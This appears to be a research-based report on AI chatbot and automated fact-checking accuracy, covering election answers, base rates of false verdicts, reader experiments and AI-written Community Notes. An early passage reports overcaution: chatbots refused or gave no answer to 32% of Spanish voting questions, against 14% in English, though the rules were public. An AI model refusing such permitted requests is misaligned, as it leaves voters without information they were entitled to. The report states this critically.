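Error rates varied widely around the average. A third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products contributed equally to the sample, the other four averaged about 7%. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, as McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The nonprofit says it got comparable results from the public website.

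In Spanish, 32% of the questions about voting led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. The voting rules were public, so Spanish-speaking voters gained nothing from the refusals, though a benchmark that rewards abstention might count some of them as caution.

### Why the error rates differ

The answer depends partly on how each test defines an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed for accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only 36% contained a factual error. In the other large tests, the same answers can also be counted strictly or leniently.

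| Test | Subject | Strict count | Lenient count |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, October 2025 | News in general | 45% had a significant problem of any kind | 20% had a major problem with accuracy |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Elections | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources | 36% contained a factual error |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | Foreign propaganda | About 25% did not clearly debunk the story | 7% did not challenge it at all |
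| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | How to vote | 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate | 5.9% could mislead a voter |

In each test, the strict count is two to four times the lenient one, so a headline can make the same chatbots look fairly good or very bad depending on which count it uses. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were "incomplete or outdated". That is more than double the 13.9% in the table, but an answer can be incomplete without containing anything false.

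The same model could also look much more reliable on yes-or-no questions than on open ones. Each of NPR's questions was about one central claim, and its reporters did not check every other sentence in the answers. A general question such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" produces an answer with many facts, any of which can be wrong. If answers contain ten facts each, and each fact independently has a 97% chance of being right, about 26% of the answers will include at least one error.

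Results for one product may not apply to another, even from the same company. The version that developers use can lack the search tools or safeguards of the public website, and free users may get a weaker model than paying ones. Products also differ in which web pages they can read. In an audit of 12,600 answers about current news, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) found that 28.5% of Grok 4's answers cited the BBC, compared with 0.2% of GPT-5's and none of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. The institute thinks the companies' different policies on copying and licensing web pages almost certainly explain the gap. When the BBC has the best report on an event, a chatbot that cannot open it has to rely on another source.

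That other source may address a slightly different question. One audit question came from a BBC Hindi article that put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%. A chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave the more widely quoted 10–12%, and answered 10%. The audit found milder versions of this problem in most regions outside the English-speaking world.

The age of the news is the hardest factor to separate from the others. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites an August 2025 NewsGuard test in which ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time. It is hard to tell how much chatbots had improved by NPR's test a year later, which found a failure rate of 7%, because the chatbots, the stories and the definition of failure had all changed, and the two tests may have used stories of different ages.

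None of the rates in the table covers only the first hours of an event, which is when Grok named Crabtree and ChatGPT denied that the United States had captured Maduro. Full Fact's first round of questions comes closest, because Full Fact asks them before at least one fact-check of the claim exists. If it also published the number of correct answers in each round, readers could calculate how much less reliable chatbots are before a fact-check appears.

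## What does an error rate mean for the people who use the verdicts?

A reader who sees a post marked "false" needs to know how likely the mark is to be right. A benchmark score isn't enough to work this out, because the likelihood also depends on what share of the claims the system checks are false.

### One checker, different mixes of claims

Suppose a checker catches 90% of false claims and clears 90% of true ones. In a typical benchmark of 1,000 claims, about 650 are false. The checker marks 585 of those as false, along with 35 of the 350 true claims, so 585 of its 620 "false" verdicts, or 94%, are right.

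Now suppose the same checker runs on 1,000 ordinary posts, of which only 50 are false. It catches 45 of them but also marks 95 of the 950 true posts. Only 45 of its 140 "false" verdicts, or 32%, are right. The checker is 90% accurate in both cases. What changed is the base rate, the share of claims that are false. In general,

share of "false" verdicts that are right = s × p ÷ [s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)]

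where p is the base rate, s is the share of false claims the checker catches and c is the share of true claims it clears. The table applies this to 1,000 claims, with s and c both at 0.9.

| Base rate | False claims caught | True claims wrongly marked | "False" verdicts that are right | "True" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 585 | 35 | 94% | 83% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
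| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 97% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 99% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 99.9% |

The second row probably roughly fits someone who asks a chatbot about a suspicious post, since Grok rates about half of such posts as true. A platform that scans every post likely belongs much further down the table, though nobody knows exactly what share of its posts are true.

To keep 94% of its "false" verdicts right when 5% of claims are false, the checker would have to clear about 99.7% of true claims. Benchmarks contain too few true claims to measure this well. AVeriTeC's 2024 test set has roughly 460 supported claims, on which a checker that clears 99.7% would make one or two errors and one that clears 99% would make four or five, a difference that chance could easily hide.

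The calculation also assumes that s and c stay the same when the claims change. They may not, because ordinary true posts could be easier to recognize as true than the borderline statements journalists choose to check. The 32% is therefore only an illustration.

X faces this problem in practice. Its Community Notes system now lets software propose notes, and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company supplies the software with posts. The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day, and several users have asked for a check on each one. The largest has about 24,000 and includes posts with only a single sign of doubt, such as someone asking Grok whether the post is true. The share of posts that earned a helpful note from a human writer was about 19 times as high in the smallest feed as in the largest.

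X's own note-writing program is therefore stricter with the larger feeds, and it discards 83% of the posts in the largest one before it writes anything. This limits false alarms and keeps its success rate similar across the feeds, but the program also misses more falsehoods, because the share of those human-noted posts that it considers falls from 73% to 56%.

### What readers do with a verdict

A wrong verdict does more harm if readers believe it. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 2,159 Americans and 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines. Others also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5, could click to reveal one, or saw one written by a person. One group said whether they believed each headline, and a separate group said whether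 they would share it.

ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. So 18 of its 22 "false" verdicts, or 82%, were right. If 5% of headlines were false instead of half, the same error rates would mean that only 19% of its "false" verdicts were right.

The researchers measured discernment, the percentage of true headlines that people believed minus the percentage of false ones. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points.

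ChatGPT's mistakes caused the clearest harm. Belief in the four true headlines that it called false fell by nearly 13 points. Belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9 points, perhaps because people took its uncertainty as a sign that the story might be true. But people were 11 points more willing to share the true headlines that it got right.

The 18-point gain mainly shows the benefit of correct verdicts. It is weak evidence that people trust human fact-checkers more than AI, because participants didn't know that people had written the human fact-checks. Those fact-checks also always gave a definite, correct verdict and commented on the publisher's reliability, while ChatGPT hedged on most of the true headlines.

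A newer, more accurate model should therefore help readers more, and it does. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans rate their trust in recent political headlines from 1 to 5, discuss them with a chatbot and rate them again. The chatbot used GPT-5.1 with web search and had a left-leaning and a right-leaning version. They judged 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the type of headline and the study. The table shows the average change in trust.

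| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, but a wrong "false" lowered trust in a true headline about as much as a correct "true" raised it. "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, whereas ChatGPT's uncertain answers in the earlier experiment raised it. Readers' reactions to an abstention may depend on how it is worded.

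The study probably overstates the chatbots' accuracy, because the false headlines came from fact-checking sites and the chatbots were told to cite such sites where possible. The study also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change could come from thinking again. In an experiment described in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received messages from a model moved 0.35 points towards accuracy, but the control group also moved 0.10 points.

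These reactions make the base rate more important. Suppose a platform labels only the posts its software judges false, as most warning systems do. With the 90% checker and a base rate of 5%, the labels would lower trust in 45 false posts by 0.78 points each and in 95 true posts by 0.96 points each. True posts would lose 2.6 times as much trust in total as false ones. Labelling true posts as well would reverse the balance, because the checker would correctly endorse 855 of them. The exact ratio means little, since labels in a feed may affect people less than a conversation. But a system that only issues warnings needs a very low rate of false alarms.

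People's politics can also affect how they react to a verdict. Renault and colleagues tested AI fact-checks on 1,592 Americans and found effects on belief about as large as those of professional fact-checks. When people knew which model had written the text, their reactions split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity. In He's experiment, it made little difference whether a chatbot's politics matched the user's. Those chatbots were new to the participants, whereas many people already have an opinion of Grok.

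### What professional fact-checkers want

If staff at a fact-checking organisation can spot a wrong verdict, they can catch it before the public sees it, so the error mainly wastes their time. This helps to explain why professionals welcome software for some tasks and distrust it for others.

The ten fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed were most positive about software for finding claims. Six used it to monitor social media or live debates, including a tool from Full Fact AI, the software arm of the British charity Full Fact. Most didn't care how the software worked, because they could ignore a bad suggestion. A Nigerian journalist had learned from experience that Full Fact's tool tended to pick out figures and words like "highest" and "lowest".

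The journalists were more careful with evidence. A Ukrainian journalist's team asked ChatGPT about public figures in Ukraine and got wrong answers. A Polish editor found it more useful for answering questions about long documents he had uploaded, where he controlled the source. Language was perhaps the biggest obstacle. A Nigerian journalist said that most tools couldn't process his accent, while an Argentine colleague praised a transcription tool made in Argentina.

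They were sceptical about verdicts. Several didn't understand the confidence scores that tools display, and one asked what the difference between 65 and 74 meant. Another said that a 70% score with no explanation would make him trust a tool less, so good calibration alone would not satisfy him. He said it would be "amazing" if the tool gave a reason for the doubt, such as a source whose author had often retracted papers.

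Above all, fact-checkers wanted to be able to repeat a tool's work. They wanted it to list which sources it had searched, what terms it had used, and how it had narrowed the results. Some avoided paid software because their readers could not use it to repeat the check. One tool's explanation was a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which an American journalist found impossible to follow.

Some tools already match these wishes fairly well. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, lists Full Fact's "robochecking", which compares claims with data from Britain's Office for National Statistics, along with ClaimBuster and a browser plugin for verifying images and video. It also notes that few newsrooms have adopted such tools. Matching a repeated claim to an old fact-check also suits professionals, because a colleague has already reached the verdict. According to Media Rights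 Agenda's *Poynter Institute Releases 2025 Fact-Checkers Report, Highlighting Crisis, Growth in Industry*, fact-checkers increasingly use AI, but mainly to speed up research, translation and production.

There is little evidence of how much time these tools save. The closest case is in *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), which covers Norwegian newsrooms during the 2025 election. All four managers interviewed said that internal AI tools had made the work more efficient, and the journalists partly agreed. One journalist used AI to find the parties' positions for an election quiz and later admitted that this had caused errors in the quiz. These are impressions from interviews, and an estimate of the time saved would have to subtract the time spent checking and correcting the output.

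### AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes offers much better data, because X publishes every note and rating. Software has been able to propose notes since September 2025, but users still decide which ones appear. X displays a note only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. A displayed note has therefore passed human review, like a professional fact-check, but the reviewers are volunteers.

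*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes an AI note writer that Li and Bakker built and ran on X for three months from November 2025. One model searched for evidence, and another decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. Li and Bakker compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes higher, with the largest difference among moderates.

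Yet X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The software had no access to a post until enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22, against 51). When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* gives the opposite result for display rates. Between September 2025 and March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. This comparison covers all posts, which favours the AI writers because they work from posts that users have already flagged. About 18% of the human notes said that a post was not misleading, and X doesn't display those. Leaving them out would raise the human rate to 11% at most, which is still below the AI rate.

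In Li and Bakker's data, the most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary. Raters gave this reason in 37% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. Often the software had taken a joke or an opinion literally. These unnecessary notes are the false alarms in the base-rate calculation, and here raters can stop them before most users see them.

AI accounts have since come to write most displayed notes. In the programme's early months, the Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of the notes displayed each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3%, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. By June, Miller and colleagues report, X's own program alone wrote 52% of displayed notes while using only 22% of all ratings. The program saves raters' time partly by deleting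 its own notes when early ratings are poor, sometimes after only three ratings. The number of notes displayed each day, counting those by both people and software, has grown by 86% since the launch.

Software has sped up the writing of notes but not their rating. When X's program and another writer both wrote notes on the same post, the program's note came first 60% of the time. But R Street found that AI notes took about as long to get a verdict from raters as human notes did, with medians of 6.0 and 6.3 hours.

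A displayed note is one that people with different views found helpful, which is not quite the same as being accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study that judged 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that study appeared in 2024, before the AI writers were introduced. Miller and his co-authors also work for the company whose software they evaluate, though they have published its code.

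### Should a person still decide?

Full automation would remove the hours of waiting. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) notes that Community Notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has already happened. A late note can still do some good, since one study found that reposts fell by 46% once a note appeared, but most of the audience has already seen the post. A verdict that arrived in about a minute, Grok's usual reply time, would reach far more of them.

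Volume is another strong argument against leaving verdicts to people. X's largest feed for note writers contains about 55 posts a day for each of the world's fact-checking projects, and a single check can take days. The projects are also losing capacity. PolitiFact (2026) reports that three times as many projects closed as opened in 2025, and the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) reports that more than a third of those surveyed had cut staff. Volunteers cannot keep up either. Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) collected a set of notes on American politics for *GITSEARCH*, and about 92% of the notes never received enough suitable ratings for a decision, which left readers without a verdict.

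Models can write in far more languages than any newsroom, but this is a weaker argument for automated fact-checking than it seems. Their error rates have varied widely between languages, and the places with the fewest fact-checkers may also be where nobody notices the errors. On X, Grok drafts "collaborative notes" that users help revise, but automatic checks reject drafts in any language other than English, so the gap between languages remains.

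The main argument for keeping a person in charge is that software raises too many false alarms when false claims are rare. At a base rate of 5%, the 90% checker marks 140 of 1,000 posts as false. Suppose a person reviews only those 140, is also right 90% of the time, and makes errors unrelated to the software's. About 40 of the 45 false posts and 10 of the 95 true ones would keep the label, so 81% of the published "false" verdicts would be right instead of 32%. Even a reviewer who was right 75% of the time would raise the figure to 59%. However, the review would delay verdicts and clear a few false posts that the software had caught.

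Human feedback can also improve the text. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of collaborative notes and found that revisions made them more helpful, especially when someone had challenged the draft's main claim. But X displayed these notes less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, largely because too few users took part.

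AI fact-checkers also depend on human reporting. R Street found that the AI writers mostly cited outlets such as Reuters, the BBC and Snopes, and the language models tested by DeVerna and colleagues scored high only when they were given PolitiFact's conclusions. This dependence is a good reason to keep paying for reporting, but it doesn't show that a person must approve each verdict.

It is less clear whether people judge breaking news better than AI does. Li and Bakker argue that people handle new situations and fast-moving events better, and Miller and colleagues say that human notes often do well on such topics. R Street, however, found that AI notes about war and conflict succeeded more often than human ones. The AI writers may have avoided the hardest posts, since Li and Bakker's program declined to write a note on 7% of posts for lack of evidence. No one has compared human and AI notes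 on the same posts in the first hours of an event.

Human review helps most when the reviewer does not simply follow the software. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that people and AI are more accurate together when they judge independently and someone then combines their answers. A newsroom could do this by hiding the software's verdict until the fact-checker has reached their own, although the same mistaken report could still mislead both.
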